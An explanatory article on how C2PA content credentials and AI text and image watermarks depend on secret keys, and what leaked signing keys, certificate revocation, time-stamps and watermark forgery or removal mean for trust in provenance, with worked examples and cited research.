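# What happens to content provenance schemes when signing keys or watermark secrets leak

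## How content credentials and watermarks depend on secrets

Content provenance schemes are methods for showing where an image, video, sound recording or text came from. Two kinds are in wide use. A content credential is a signed record, attached to a media file, of how the file was made or edited. The main standard for these records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry consortium. A watermark is a pattern in the content itself, in the pixels of an image or the word choices of a text, that a detector can find but people do not notice.

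Content credentials and watermarks have moved from proposals to legal duties. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of generative AI to mark their output in machine-readable form. According to PPC Land, a digital marketing trade outlet, the accompanying code of practice says that images, audio and video should carry at least two layers of marking, and that free-form text longer than 200 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) should carry a watermark. PPC Land also reports that Google had put its watermark, SynthID, on more than 100 billion images and videos by May 2026.

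Content credentials depend on private numbers used to produce signatures, and watermarks depend on a key or trained software that outsiders are not supposed to have.

### One photograph through C2PA

When a press photographer takes a picture with a camera that supports C2PA, the camera first computes a hash of the image data. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short number of fixed length, and changing a single pixel gives a completely different number. The camera stores this hash in an "assertion", C2PA's word for one statement about the file. Other assertions list the actions that produced the file, here "created", and may hold details of the camera, a thumbnail and the location. Only the list of actions and the hash, which ties the record to the image, are compulsory (C2PA, 2025).

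Next the camera writes a claim, which lists the assertions with a hash of each, and signs it. The assertions, claim and signature make up the manifest, which the camera embeds in the JPEG file. The signature covers the claim, the claim fixes the assertions, and one of the assertions fixes the pixels, so nobody can alter the picture or its stated location afterwards without detection. If the photo desk crops the image, the editing software adds a new manifest to the existing ones, as C2PA describes in its guidance for implementers.

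The signature alone shows only that the holder of some key signed the claim. To identify the signer, an organisation called a certificate authority (CA) issues a certificate, which is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given signer. CAs often work through intermediate certificates, which let their holders issue further certificates under the CA's "root" certificate. Under the C2PA specification, the camera includes its own certificate and any intermediate ones in the manifest. It should leave out the root, because the software that checks the file already has a trust list of the roots it accepts.

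The manifest can also carry evidence about the time of signing. Before signing, the camera should check with the CA that the certificate is still valid and store the response. It can also send a hash to a time-stamping authority, which returns a signed date and time. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists* page compares this service to a notary. Years later, a verifier can use the time-stamp to check that the signature was made while the certificate was in force. The time-stamp also affects which pictures still validate if the CA revokes the certificate. Because cameras in the field may be offline, C2PA lets someone add the time-stamp later, as long as the certificate has not expired. Without a time-stamp, the manifest stops validating once the certificate expires.

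Now a reader downloads the photograph and opens it in a validator, the software that checks credentials. The validator recomputes the hashes, tests the signature with the public key in the certificate, follows the certificates up to the trust list, and looks at the time-stamp and the revocation status. The specification defines three verdicts, each of which includes the one before:

- Well-Formed: the manifest obeys the rules of the format.
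- Valid: the signature also checks out, it dates from the certificate's validity period, and there is no sign that the CA has revoked the certificate.
- Trusted: the certificate also leads back to a CA on the validator's list.

A manifest signed with a certificate from an unlisted CA can reach Valid but no higher. Anyone with ordinary software can set up a CA and issue a certificate in a famous name, so validators need the trust list to tell a camera maker from a stranger using its name. Signers and time-stamping authorities have separate lists. C2PA froze an older interim list on 1 January 2026, and validators may still consult it during the transition, but they must distinguish its signers from those on the official list.

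A Trusted verdict means that a key belonging to a listed signer signed this exact file. C2PA states that credentials do not indicate whether the recorded information is true. If someone else signs a file with a copy of that key, the file gets the same verdict.

### Why anyone can check a signature and only the key holder can make one

The signer generates two linked numbers, keeps one as the private signing key and publishes the other as the public key. RSA, one of the signature methods C2PA allows, is a simple example.

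Suppose a signer multiplies two prime numbers, 3 and 11, to get 33, and publishes 33 together with an exponent, 3. The signer also uses the primes to work out a private exponent, 7. Raising a number to the 7th power, raising the result to the 3rd, and keeping only remainders after division by 33 gives back the original number. If a photograph's hash is 4, the signer computes 4⁷ = 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 16, and 16 is the signature. Someone who knows only the public numbers can check it by computing 16³ = 4,096, which leaves a remainder of 4. That matches the photograph's hash, so the signature is valid. The same signature would fail the check if attached to a picture whose hash is 5.

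To sign a different picture, a forger needs the 7, and the known way to find it is to factor 33 into its two primes. That is easy for 33, but C2PA's minimum for RSA is a 2,048-bit number, which has more than 600 digits. No known method lets existing computers factor a number that large in any practical time. Real signatures also add padding to the hash, which the toy version leaves out. The other permitted methods use elliptic curves instead of primes, and they also make it impractical to work out the secret key from the public one.

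The validator therefore needs no secret, so a company can hand out a hundred million copies of it without giving anyone the power to sign.

### A watermark in a text

Watermarks mostly lack this split between making and checking. A language model writes one token at a time, drawing each from a set of candidates with different probabilities, and often several of them would work. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), which describes the watermark in Claude models' output, gives the example of a sentence about cold weather that could continue with "overcast" or "grey". A watermark uses many such low-stakes choices.

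In *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues proposed the version that is easiest to follow. *Watermarking for Byzantine Robust LLM Training* (2026) describes a common form of it. Before each new token, the software hashes the last few tokens together with a secret key and uses the result to seed a random number generator. The generator divides the vocabulary into a favoured ("green") list, holding a share γ of all tokens, and a "red" list with the rest. The software then adds a fixed amount to the scores of the green tokens, so the model picks them somewhat more often. The division depends on the preceding tokens, so a word that is green in one sentence may be red in the next, and the reader sees no general preference for particular words. *More Haste, Less Speed* (2026) notes that most existing detection methods adopt or resemble this framework.

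The detector needs the text and the key, though not the language model. It rebuilds the green list at every position, counts the number s of favoured tokens among the T in the text, and computes a score. In the standard form, which *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision--Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation* (2026) also uses, the score is

z = (s − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

The numerator is how many more favoured tokens the text has than chance would give. The denominator is the standard deviation of the favoured-token count in text written without the key.

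In a text of T = 200 tokens with γ = 0.5, a person who has never seen the key will use about 100 tokens from the favoured list, with a standard deviation of √50, or roughly 7. If the detector finds s = 130, then z = 30/7.07 ≈ 4.2. Unmarked text of this length would reach 130 or more only about once in 75,000 tries. The detector will report the text as watermarked if the operator sets the threshold at z = 4, but not at z = 5. That choice determines the false positive rate, the share of unmarked content that the detector wrongly reports as marked. Length also matters a great deal. The same proportion in a text of 20 tokens, 13 favoured ones, gives z ≈ 1.3, and unmarked text would reach that count about one time in eight. These odds assume that tokens fall on the list independently of one another, which is less realistic for repetitive text.

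Claude's watermark, a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, uses the key and a few preceding words in place of an ordinary random number generator when the model picks each word. It does not push up the scores of favoured words, as some other schemes do. This kind of watermark is weak where the model has little freedom, as Anthropic concedes. Only one next word is correct after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", for example, and most computer code is similarly exact.

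In either version, the detector uses the same key as the generator, so anyone who has the key to check a text for a watermark also has the key to add one.

### How image watermarks differ

*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind uses a pair of neural networks to watermark images, which have no sequence of word choices to steer. The encoder faintly alters the finished image. The decoder returns a score for whether a watermark is present and, separately, a payload, a hidden string of bits that can distinguish one customer or AI model from another. The variant for outside partners fits 136 bits into a 512-by-512-pixel image.

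Gowal and colleagues reject the usual assumption that the bits behave like fair coin flips, so they have no simple formula for how often a match would occur by chance. Instead, they calibrate the decoder on images that they know to be marked or unmarked. They ran their benchmarks at a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent. At that rate, a service that scanned a billion unmarked images would raise a million false alarms.

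Some watermark secrets are ordinary keys, such as those from which the system derives payloads. Others are the encoder and decoder networks themselves, which are harder to replace than a key. The provider can retrain the decoder at any time, but images marked by an old encoder stay in circulation, and the provider still has to recognise them.

### Who holds which secret

| Holder | Secret | Use |
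|---|---|---|
| Camera or phone | Signing key, in the device or in the maker's cloud | Signs manifests for new pictures |
| Software company | Signing key, often on its servers | Signs manifests for edited or AI-generated files |
| Certificate authority | Keys behind its root and intermediate certificates | Issues certificates |
| Time-stamp service | Its own signing key | Signs statements of date and time |
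| Watermark provider | Watermark key; for images, also the encoder | Marks content |
| Detector operator | The same watermark key; for images, the decoder | Looks for the mark |

The same company often provides the watermark and runs the detector. PPC Land reports that Google runs SynthID verification on its own servers and has not published an image decoder. Anthropic also keeps its key and answers queries through a detection service, open at first to select enterprises. But when a provider sells watermarking as a service, Gowal and colleagues point out, customers get pairs of marked and unmarked images and potentially some of the secrets.

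### Three different failures

People speak loosely of a provenance scheme being "hacked", and the word covers at least three events with different remedies.

In key extraction, somebody obtains a copy of the signing key itself. They can then use it on any computer to sign any file, as often as they like. These signatures are mathematically as valid as the owner's, so a validator can't distinguish them by the signature alone. A leaked watermark key is a comparable loss, except that watermarks have no certificate to revoke.

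Signing misuse means getting a device or service to sign false content without extracting its key. The simplest method, which requires no technical skill, is to photograph a fabricated picture displayed on a good screen. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports on an iPhone 18 Pro camera mode, outside C2PA, that signs pixel data at the sensor and then develops the image in Apple's cloud under an Apple signature. Developers discussing the design online objected that someone could photograph a screen. Stronger key protection does not prevent this, because the device uses the key as its designers intended. C2PA's requirements for conforming products therefore treat the security of the signing key separately from that of the environment that generates the credential, and the signer's certificate records the level of security the product reached.

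The remaining failure affects only watermarks. An outsider studies marked content, or the detector's answers, and learns enough about the pattern to imitate or erase it without having the key. Modern signature schemes aim to prevent this, so that collecting a million signatures should not help anyone forge another. That is much harder to guarantee for a watermark, because the detector depends on some regularity that persists across outputs, and a patient observer may be able to estimate it. Gowal and colleagues include this among the threats they tested against. They state that perfect security is impossible and aim instead to make the main attacks difficult and resource-intensive.

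Confusing these events leads to the wrong fix. Revoking a certificate is the right response to a stolen signing key, but a camera with a new certificate will still sign a photograph of a screen. Replacing a watermark key shuts out someone who stole the old one, but someone who learned the old pattern from outputs can try to learn the new one the same way.

### Forgery and removal

Attackers usually aim for either forgery, which makes content carry a credential or watermark that its supposed source never gave it, or removal, which makes marked content pass as unmarked.

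A forged credential harms the signer it names and everyone who trusts that signer, because it makes a fabricated scene appear to be backed by a camera maker or a news agency. Forging an AI company's watermark can instead make an authentic photograph look machine-made, which harms the photographer and anyone who needs the picture as evidence. It can also link an incriminating image to a company whose model didn't produce it.

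Removing a credential takes no secret and little effort. A screenshot doesn't preserve it, and many platforms strip it from uploads without meaning any harm. This hurts honest sources, whose pictures then have no visible history. As a partial remedy, C2PA lets the signer store a copy of the manifest in a repository and hide a watermark in the image that leads a validator back to that copy. Removing an AI company's watermark hurts the people it would have warned, including anyone a fake depicts. Still, a missing watermark is not a false claim about where an image came from, since an unmarked image may be a photograph, the output of a generator that never took part in the scheme, or a marked file that someone has scrubbed.

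How much watermark removal and forgery matter depends on who has access to the encoder and decoder. Gowal and colleagues argue that when either is open, removal is so easy that defending against it loses much of its point, and forgery becomes the greater concern. They propose defences that include payloads derived from private keys and a second check that compares the image with a stored record of what the provider's models generated.

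## What a stolen signing key allows and what revocation can undo

Someone who copies a signing key can attach valid credentials to any file until the certificate authority (CA) revokes the certificate and validators receive the revocation. Revocation stops new forgeries from passing in validators that check for it. It has much less effect on forgeries already in circulation, and it can invalidate authentic pictures signed with the same key.

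### What C2PA assumes about attackers

C2PA publishes its threat model in *Security Considerations*, a companion to its technical specification. The document lists possible attacks and gives advice but sets no requirements. It assumes that attackers can read every public file and manifest, use signing software as ordinary customers do, and publish to a large audience. It also assumes that they have no access to private keys, although they may try to get it.

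The same document nevertheless analyses a stolen key. A thief might break into a signing service, take over a customer's account there, or steal the hardware that made the picture. Forgeries signed with the key pass validation only in its owner's name, and they keep passing until the revocation reaches the people or systems the thief wants to fool. C2PA advises signers to keep keys in hardware security modules, which use a key without releasing it, to use separate keys for separate tools, and to revoke a key as soon as they suspect it has been compromised.

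An attacker who tricks a CA into issuing a certificate gets the same power as one who steals a signing key. C2PA (2025) describes a Certificate Policy that CAs must meet to join the trust list, so *Security Considerations* is out of date where it states that C2PA sets no requirements for issuing signing keys.

An attacker who misuses signing software can get unauthorized statements signed without obtaining the key. C2PA's example is a camera whose maker signs only statements about the hardware and the shot. If an attacker adds a statement about someone's identity, viewers may think the maker verified it. C2PA therefore recommends that signing services check each request against a list of the statements they support.

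Adam Shostack, who writes about threat modelling, reviewed an earlier version of the document in *C2PA Threat Modeling*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog. He found it readable and reasonably complete, and was glad that it stated its assumptions. But he pointed out that the stolen-key threat violates the assumption that attackers have no keys. Someone who relies on that assumption could think a Trusted verdict rules out forgery.

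Shostack also asked for a section on "accepted dangers", meaning risks that the designers know about and leave alone, and a list of controls for each kind of implementer, such as protections against key extraction for camera makers. Another request was for an explicit discussion of non-repudiation, the property that signers cannot later deny having signed. The current version's passage on this covers only how a certificate identifies the signer. It does not cover what happens after a theft, when the key's owner can plausibly disown any file, including a genuine but embarrassing one.

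### How far the damage spreads

If every camera has its own key, a thief who extracts one can forge pictures only under that camera's certificate. The maker can have that certificate revoked without affecting any honest user except the camera's owner.

A stolen key does more damage when a company uses it to sign all its customers' files. The thief can pass off anything as the output of the company's product, and revoking the key may invalidate the customers' genuine files along with the forgeries. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, maintains a list of verified news publishers and does not accept a certificate that a vendor uses to sign for several organisations because, it says, listing one would make all the vendor's customers verified publishers. The rule also means that someone who steals one listed publisher's key cannot use it to sign in another's name.

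A CA's key is more dangerous still, because the thief can issue new certificates and sign forgeries in the names of companies whose own keys were never stolen. The CA can revoke an intermediate certificate if its key is stolen, but no higher authority can revoke a root, so C2PA has to remove it from the trust list. C2PA warns that it may also have to remove a root after a much smaller theft, if the stolen key's certificate cannot be revoked. Removing a root invalidates every manifest under it.

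A thief who steals only a time-stamp service's key cannot produce a credential in anyone's name, but can put false dates on signatures. A thief who also had a stolen signing key could make a forgery in June that appears to date from February, before the theft. The specification does not require validators to check whether a CA has revoked a time-stamp service's certificate. If C2PA or a validator's operator removes the service from the list, the validator will ignore its accurate time-stamps too. Older pictures that depended on them will then fail validation if the signer's certificate has expired.

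| Stolen key | What the thief can do | Remedy | Honest files that the remedy may invalidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One device's key | Sign any file as that device | Revoke its certificate | Pictures from that device |
| A company's shared key | Sign any file as the company | Revoke its certificate | Files of every customer who used the key |
| A CA's key | Issue certificates in other names | Revoke the intermediate certificate, or withdraw the root from the trust list | Files of every signer under that certificate |
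| A time-stamp service's key | Put false dates on signatures | Remove the service from the time-stamp trust list | Older files that relied on its dates |

### Four ways to withdraw trust

A certificate revocation list is a file in which a CA names the certificates it has revoked. To check one certificate, software has to download the whole list. C2PA forbids signing software from using these lists because each CA has a separate one to fetch and the lists can be large.

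The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) lets a validator query the CA's server about a single certificate. The server returns a signed response of "good", "revoked" or "unknown", with the period that the response covers and, if the certificate is revoked, the revocation date. A query can reveal to an observer which file someone is checking, so C2PA makes queries optional for validators.

*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026), an independent security analysis of C2PA, argues that both decisions are mistaken. It argues that the system cannot meet its security goals unless validators check for revocation, and that revocation lists protect privacy better than OCSP does. Someone who downloads a complete list does not reveal which certificate they are checking.

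The signer can also make the query before signing and store the answer in the manifest, which is called stapling. The press photographer's camera should do this. C2PA recommends the same for any intermediate certificates, and software that handles the file later can add newer answers. A stored answer works offline and discloses nothing about the reader. But it reflects only what the CA knew on the day of signing, when a key theft may not yet have been noticed.

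The Content Authenticity Initiative argues that time-stamps make online queries unnecessary when someone views a file, because a validator can use them to confirm that the certificate was valid at the time of signing. This argument holds for certificates that have only expired. If the CA has revoked the certificate, the validator must still obtain the revocation date to compare with the time-stamp.

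Online queries and stored answers both require the CA to run a status service. C2PA recommends that certificates point to one, and IPTC requires this of the CAs it accepts. Those CAs must also require signers to report any key handling that breaks the rules, and must revoke the certificate after such a report.

Removal from the trust list affects a whole CA, but it can be limited by date because each CA's entry can have a start date and an end date. The validator compares these with the file's time-stamp or, if the file has none, with the present time. C2PA can therefore stop trusting a CA from a chosen day and still trust files time-stamped before then. Files without a time-stamp fail once the end date passes. The specification provides no such dates for time-stamp services.

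### What a validator must do

The rules below come from version 2.3 of the specification, which C2PA (2026) published in January. Version 2.4 appeared in April, and Golaszewski and colleagues report that it addresses none of their concerns.

A validator must "attempt to discover the revocation status" of the signer's certificate and of the CA certificates above it. Under the detailed rules, however, if the signer's certificate includes no way to look up its status, the validator treats it as not revoked.

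If the manifest contains a stored "good" answer, the validator checks that it comes from a server authorized to respond for the CA, and that the file has a valid time-stamp that falls within or before the period the answer covers. If so, the validator may report that the certificate was not revoked at the time of signing. It may also make an online check "for additional assurance", but this is optional. If a stored answer meets the same conditions except that it reads "revoked", and there is no acceptable "good" answer, the validator must reject the manifest. The specification does not call for comparing dates in that case.

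Without a usable stored answer, the validator may query the CA. If the CA answers that it has revoked the certificate, a file passes if its time-stamp is earlier than the revocation date, and the validator must reject it if the time-stamp is later. A file with no valid time-stamp fails because the validator cannot establish that it was signed before the revocation. For such files, the software library *c2pa-crypto 0.7.2* compares the revocation date with the present time, and the newer *c2pa 0.82.1* also applies current-time rules when no signing time is attested. The signature also fails if the validator finds that the CA certificate was already revoked at the time in the time-stamp, or is revoked now if there is no time-stamp.

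A validator may also end up with no revocation status for a certificate, because it skipped the check, the server didn't reply, or the server returned "unknown". In each case the specification has the validator record an informational code rather than a failure. The manifest can still be Trusted, since only a definite finding of "revoked" disqualifies it. A reader who sees only the verdict can't tell whether the CA confirmed that day that the certificate had not been revoked or the validator never checked.

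In practice, validators handle revoked certificates inconsistently. Golaszewski and colleagues gave two validators an AI-generated image signed by a camera whose certificate Nikon had revoked. Both products had passed C2PA's conformance programme, yet one reported the signature as valid and the other as invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation.

### A theft in March, discovered in June

Suppose a photo agency signs all its pictures with one key, whose certificate is valid until the end of the year. On 1 March, a thief copies the key. On 10 March, the thief signs a fabricated picture and gets a time-stamp for it from an honest service. The agency, unaware of the theft, keeps signing and time-stamping its own photos through April. On 1 June, it discovers the theft and tells the CA, which revokes the certificate that day.

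The CA could date the revocation 1 June, when it acted, or 1 March, when the agency believes the theft took place. In July, a reader checks the agency's files, none of which contains a stored revocation status. The table shows the result if the validator gets the status from the CA and compares dates, and if it gets no status.

| File | Revocation dated 1 June | Revocation dated 1 March | No status obtained |
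|---|---|---|---|
| Honest photo, time-stamped in February | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Forgery, time-stamped 10 March | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Honest photos, time-stamped in April | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Second forgery, time-stamped 5 June | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Any file without a time-stamp | Fails | Fails | Passes |

No single revocation date can reject the March forgery and keep the April photos valid, because the first requires a date no later than 10 March and the second requires a date later than the last of the photos. If the CA chooses 1 June, the fabricated picture stays in circulation under the agency's name and keeps passing validation. Choosing 1 March instead makes a month of genuine photographs fail, and a newspaper that published one of them has to explain why.

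A revocation date can separate genuine files from forgeries only if all the genuine ones were signed first. If the agency had discovered the theft on 11 March and signed nothing since the 9th, a date of 10 March would have solved the problem. Each day the agency keeps signing with the stolen key adds genuine photos that the date can't separate from the thief's. The agency also usually doesn't know when the theft happened, and choosing an early date to be safe revokes the credentials of more of its own photos. It could sign the April photos again with a new key, but the new time-stamps would date from June, and copies already published elsewhere would keep the old credentials.

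Revocation is hardest on photographers whose files have no time-stamp, which is a real problem for cameras that sign offline. These files fail validation whichever revocation date the CA picks, even if the photographer took the pictures in January, two months before the theft.

The outcome changes if the forged file contains a stored status answer from the CA. On 10 March the CA had no reason to suspect anything, so any answer it issued that day was "good". The specification allows the validator to accept the certificate based on that answer, without going online. The forgery then passes even after the CA has dated the revocation 1 March. The April photos pass for the same reason, so the rule protects both honest files and forgeries from backdated revocation.

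The online rule causes a different problem if it is read literally. It requires a file's time-stamp to fall within the period that the CA's answer covers. An answer issued in July normally covers a period that begins around then, so the validator would have to reject the February photo whatever the revocation date. The validator would also have to reject an old picture whose certificate no one has revoked, if the only answer came from an online check. C2PA can hardly intend this, since *Security Considerations* describes revocation as something that can apply to some signatures and not others, depending on their time-stamps. The table follows that apparent intention, but a programmer who implemented the rule as written would get different results.

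### What an honest time-stamp service can prevent

An honest time-stamp service takes the time from its own clock, not from the person asking. A thief who signs a picture in June can get a June time-stamp but not a February one, because backdating it would require the service's own key. Revocation therefore works against later forgeries, since a file signed once the CA has set a revocation date cannot get a time-stamp from before that date.

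A manifest may also include a signing time that the signer fills in. A thief can write anything there, so C2PA does not let validators use that field to decide whether the certificate was in force.

The time-stamp service doesn't receive the picture, and its time-stamp doesn't show whether the signing key was used by its owner or a thief. In the agency's case, the service puts an accurate date on a false image. If the CA revokes the certificate as of 1 June, that date becomes evidence in the thief's favour.

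A time-stamp shows that a signature existed by a certain time, not that it was new then, and the same signature can get another time-stamp later. C2PA gives the example of a video in which someone makes a statement before an important event. An attacker replaces the original time-stamp with one obtained after the event, so the person seems to have spoken with knowledge of it. Golaszewski and colleagues confirmed this weakness with formal methods, a mathematical way of working out everything a protocol permits, and demonstrated it on a real file. The time-stamp covers the signature, but nothing in the signed data refers to the time-stamp, so a validator cannot detect the replacement.

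C2PA suggests adding another signature that covers the original time-stamp, or uploading the file to a public place that records the date. A preserved early copy can also expose a later fraud. C2PA's guidance for implementers gives the example of a citizen journalist who films civil unrest and stores a copy of the manifest in a repository run by news organisations. Several years later, someone strips the manifest from the video, signs it again and presents it as footage of recent unrest. A news producer looks up the video in the repository, finds the older manifest with its earlier time-stamp, and decides not to trust the new one. This method requires that the original manifest survives and that the producer thinks to look for it.

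### Can manifests be validated indefinitely?

*Security Considerations* states that manifests "can be validated indefinitely", even if the signing credentials later expire or are revoked. C2PA said the same in version 1.4.

For expiry, the claim is correct only if the manifest has a valid time-stamp from when the certificate was in force. For revocation, it also depends on the revocation date the CA chooses and on any stored answer. The agency's April photos were genuine and properly time-stamped, but a validator that applies a revocation date of 1 March rejects them.

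An otherwise valid manifest depends on lists that other people maintain. The signer's CA must stay on the validator's trust list or have an end date later than the signature. If the signer's certificate has expired, the time-stamp service must also stay on a separate list. C2PA concedes in *Security Considerations* that removing a CA invalidates all the manifests under it, which contradicts the general promise. If C2PA drops a signature algorithm from its lists entirely, validators must reject every signature that uses it.

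C2PA has made a similar promise about the interim trust list it froze in January 2026. It says content signed while a certificate on that list was in force "will always be considered valid against the legacy trust model". But validators can stop using the old list, and C2PA encourages them to move to the new one.

Golaszewski and colleagues describe an image from a pilot programme run by Arizona's Secretary of State that validated in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file had not changed. It failed in several tools, including the Content Authenticity Initiative's own Verify. They report that other signed media have become unverifiable within months, partly because certificates expired. United States law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months.

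## What a leaked watermark key allows

Most watermark detectors use the same secret as the software that embeds the mark, so someone who obtains it can both forge and erase marks. A leak therefore undermines both "marked" and "unmarked" results, and the provider has no revocation date it can use to preserve trust in older content.

### What the key reveals

The green-list watermark is what cryptographers call symmetric, meaning that the marking software and the detector share one secret. Someone who has that secret can see which words in any text raise its detection score and which lower it. For image watermarks, Gowal and colleagues warn that someone with an open encoder or decoder may find a single alteration that defeats detection on many pictures.

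*Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (Milis, Sander and colleagues, 2026) measures how much this knowledge helps. A language model answered 1,000 open-ended questions in watermarked text, and simulated attackers tried to erase the watermarks. They also tried to forge watermarks on human-written answers. Some attackers had no detector, some could get a yes-or-no verdict, and some could see the score of every token, as a person with the key can. The table shows how often they succeeded against one common scheme with a single key, at a false positive rate of one in a thousand.

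| Attack | No detector | Yes-or-no verdict | Score of every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erase by changing 10% of the words | 1.5% | 1.6% | 72.2% |
| Erase by rephrasing the text | 70.4% | 81.4% | 99.9% |
| Forge by changing 10% of the words | 0.2% | 0.3% | 56.3% |
| Forge by rephrasing the text | 0.0% | 0.6% | 20.8% |

Rephrasing usually erased the mark even without a detector. A leak makes removal more certain and lets the attacker keep more of the original wording, but it makes a bigger difference to forgery, which almost never worked without the token scores. The figures also depend on the scheme. With a single-key green-list watermark, the success rate of forgery by rephrasing rose from 0.4 to 78.6 per cent, but forgery by changing a tenth of the words still succeeded only 1.3 per cent of the time.

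### How far forged marks lower the value of a detection

Suppose a platform checks 1,000,000 images, of which 200,000 come from a provider that watermarks its output. The detector finds the mark in 95 per cent of those and wrongly reports it in 0.1 per cent of the others. It therefore flags 190,000 of the provider's images and 800 of the rest, so a "marked" verdict is correct 99.6 per cent of the time.

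Now suppose the key leaks, and people put forged marks on 5 per cent of the other 800,000 images. The detector flags all 40,000 forgeries, plus 760 false positives among the remaining 760,000. The share of correct "marked" verdicts falls to 190,000 out of 230,760, or about 82 per cent. In general, if π is the provider's share of the images, d the detection rate, f the false positive rate and q the share of other images with forged marks, Bayes' rule gives

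share of "marked" verdicts that are right = πd / (πd + (1 − π)(q + (1 − q)f))

The result depends heavily on π. The last two rows below repeat the calculation for a provider that made only 10,000 of the million images.

| Provider's images | Forged marks on other images | Provider's images flagged | Other images flagged | "Marked" is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | None | 190,000 | 800 | 99.6% |
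| 200,000 | 5% | 190,000 | 40,760 | 82.3% |
| 10,000 | None | 9,500 | 990 | 90.6% |
| 10,000 | 5% | 9,500 | 50,441 | 15.8% |

The operator can't fix this by making the detector stricter. Even if the false positive rate dropped to zero without lowering the detection rate, the 82.3 per cent would rise only to 82.6, because a forged mark made with the real key can be as strong as a genuine one.

The "unmarked" verdict also becomes less reliable. Before the leak, the detector classifies 809,200 images as unmarked, and 98.8 per cent of them did not come from the provider. If people with the key erase the marks from half of the provider's 200,000 images, that share falls to about 88 per cent. The averages for both verdicts probably understate the harm in a dispute, since people tend to forge or erase marks on the images that matter to them.

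### Why the provider can't re-mark old content

After the theft in March, the photo agency could at least keep the signatures on its February pictures valid, because their time-stamps were earlier than any revocation date the certificate authority might choose.

Suppose a thief steals an AI company's watermark key, and the company switches to a new key on 1 June. Images it generates from then on carry the new mark, but earlier ones still carry the old mark, in copies on phones, websites and archives that the company doesn't control. If the company's detector keeps accepting the old key, it will also accept the thief's forgeries, including any made next year. If it stops accepting the old key, it will report all the genuine older images as unmarked, including those from before the theft.

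Setting a cutoff date for trusting watermarks doesn't help, because the mark contains no independent evidence of when someone made it. The company could hide a date in the watermark, but a thief with the key could hide any date just as easily. An outside time-stamp or dated archive copy made before the theft can still show that a particular file was already watermarked by then.

### Watermarks that nobody can detect without the key

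Cryptographers have tried to establish which of these weaknesses are unavoidable. In *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023) began with a demand on quality, that nobody without the key should be able to tell the model has a watermark. They required three properties.

- Undetectability: no feasible computation can distinguish the marked model from the original without the key, even after many queries with prompts of the tester's choice.
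- Completeness: the key holder detects any response that the model used enough randomness to write.
- Soundness: text that someone wrote independently of the key has a negligible chance of being flagged.

"Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models" measures a response's randomness by how improbable the response was, a quantity it calls empirical entropy. If the model had a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving a particular answer, that answer contains 10 bits of empirical entropy, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The paper proves that a watermark can stay undetectable only if the scheme leaves low-entropy responses unmarked. If a scheme marks responses with t bits or fewer, an outsider can detect the watermark with a number of queries that grows exponentially with t, which is practical for 10 bits but not for several hundred.

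The watermarking software lets the model write normally until the text contains enough entropy. It then combines that text with the key to produce numbers that look random to anyone without the key, and uses them instead of random draws to choose the following words. The security proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Much of cryptography depends on the same assumption.

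Christ and colleagues note that the provider could publish the key without harming the quality of the text for uses that don't involve the key. But soundness covers only text written independently of the key, so it doesn't protect against a forger who has it. *SoK* (2024), a survey of watermarking research, adds that undetectability makes it impossible to learn the keys from a model's output. However, undetectability doesn't protect against theft of the keys.

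### Detection with a public key

*Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (Fairoze, Garg and colleagues, 2023) aims for a watermark that anyone can detect but only the holder of a secret key can apply, as with digital signatures. The paper gives two practical reasons. Someone who wants to know whether an AI wrote the summary of their medical record may not want to send the summary to the AI provider. And if a company is accused in court of generating a text, the court shouldn't have to rely on that company to test it. Publishing a symmetric key would solve both problems, but would also let anyone submit large amounts of marked text to the detector that no AI had written.

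In this scheme, the model writes an opening passage freely. The software hashes this passage, signs the hash with a secret key and hides the signature in the text that follows, one bit per block of tokens. For each block, the model produces alternatives until one hashes to the required bit. A detector reads the bits back and checks the signature with the public key.

The scheme guarantees that someone with the public key and any feasible number of genuine outputs can't produce a text that passes detection unless it copies a long enough run of tokens from one of those outputs. The proof that the mark doesn't affect quality assumes that every block has a minimum amount of randomness. Error-correcting codes, which add redundancy so that a message survives some damage, let the scheme work despite a limited number of predictable blocks.

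The main drawback is that the mark survives only if a long stretch of text remains unchanged. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) gives the required length as 2ℓ(1 + s) tokens, where ℓ is the number of tokens in a block and s is the number of bits in the signature. Blocks of 16 tokens and a 256-bit signature (figures chosen here for illustration) would require 8,224 consecutive tokens, which is longer than most newspaper articles. The formula includes a factor of 2 because the surviving stretch may begin in the middle of one signed passage and must contain the whole of the next.

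Publishing the detection key does not weaken unforgeability, since the scheme is designed for everyone to have it. But anyone with the key can tell which texts are marked and confirm that an edit has destroyed the mark, which is undetectable only to people without the key. A leak of the secret embedding key is equivalent to the theft of a C2PA signing key, because the thief can put valid marks in any text with enough room for them. The provider can publish a new public key, but the signatures hidden in older texts still carry no independent date.

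### Removal when the key stays secret

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, call a watermark strong if an attacker with limited computing power can't erase it without a significant loss of quality. A weak watermark only has to survive a specified set of changes, such as a few substituted words. They proved that strong watermarks are impossible, for both public and secret detection keys, under two assumptions:

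- The attacker can judge whether a changed response is still as good an answer to the prompt as the original.
- The attacker can make random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality, and a feasible number of these changes can lead from the original to almost any other good response.

To keep its false positive rate low, the detector must treat only a small part of all good responses as marked, and the key determines which part. An attacker who makes enough random changes ends up with a good response that is unrelated to the original or the key, so the chance that the detector flags it is no higher than the false positive rate. The new response doesn't have to preserve the original's meaning. For example, a student who wants to hide the use of AI only needs another essay that would get the same grade.

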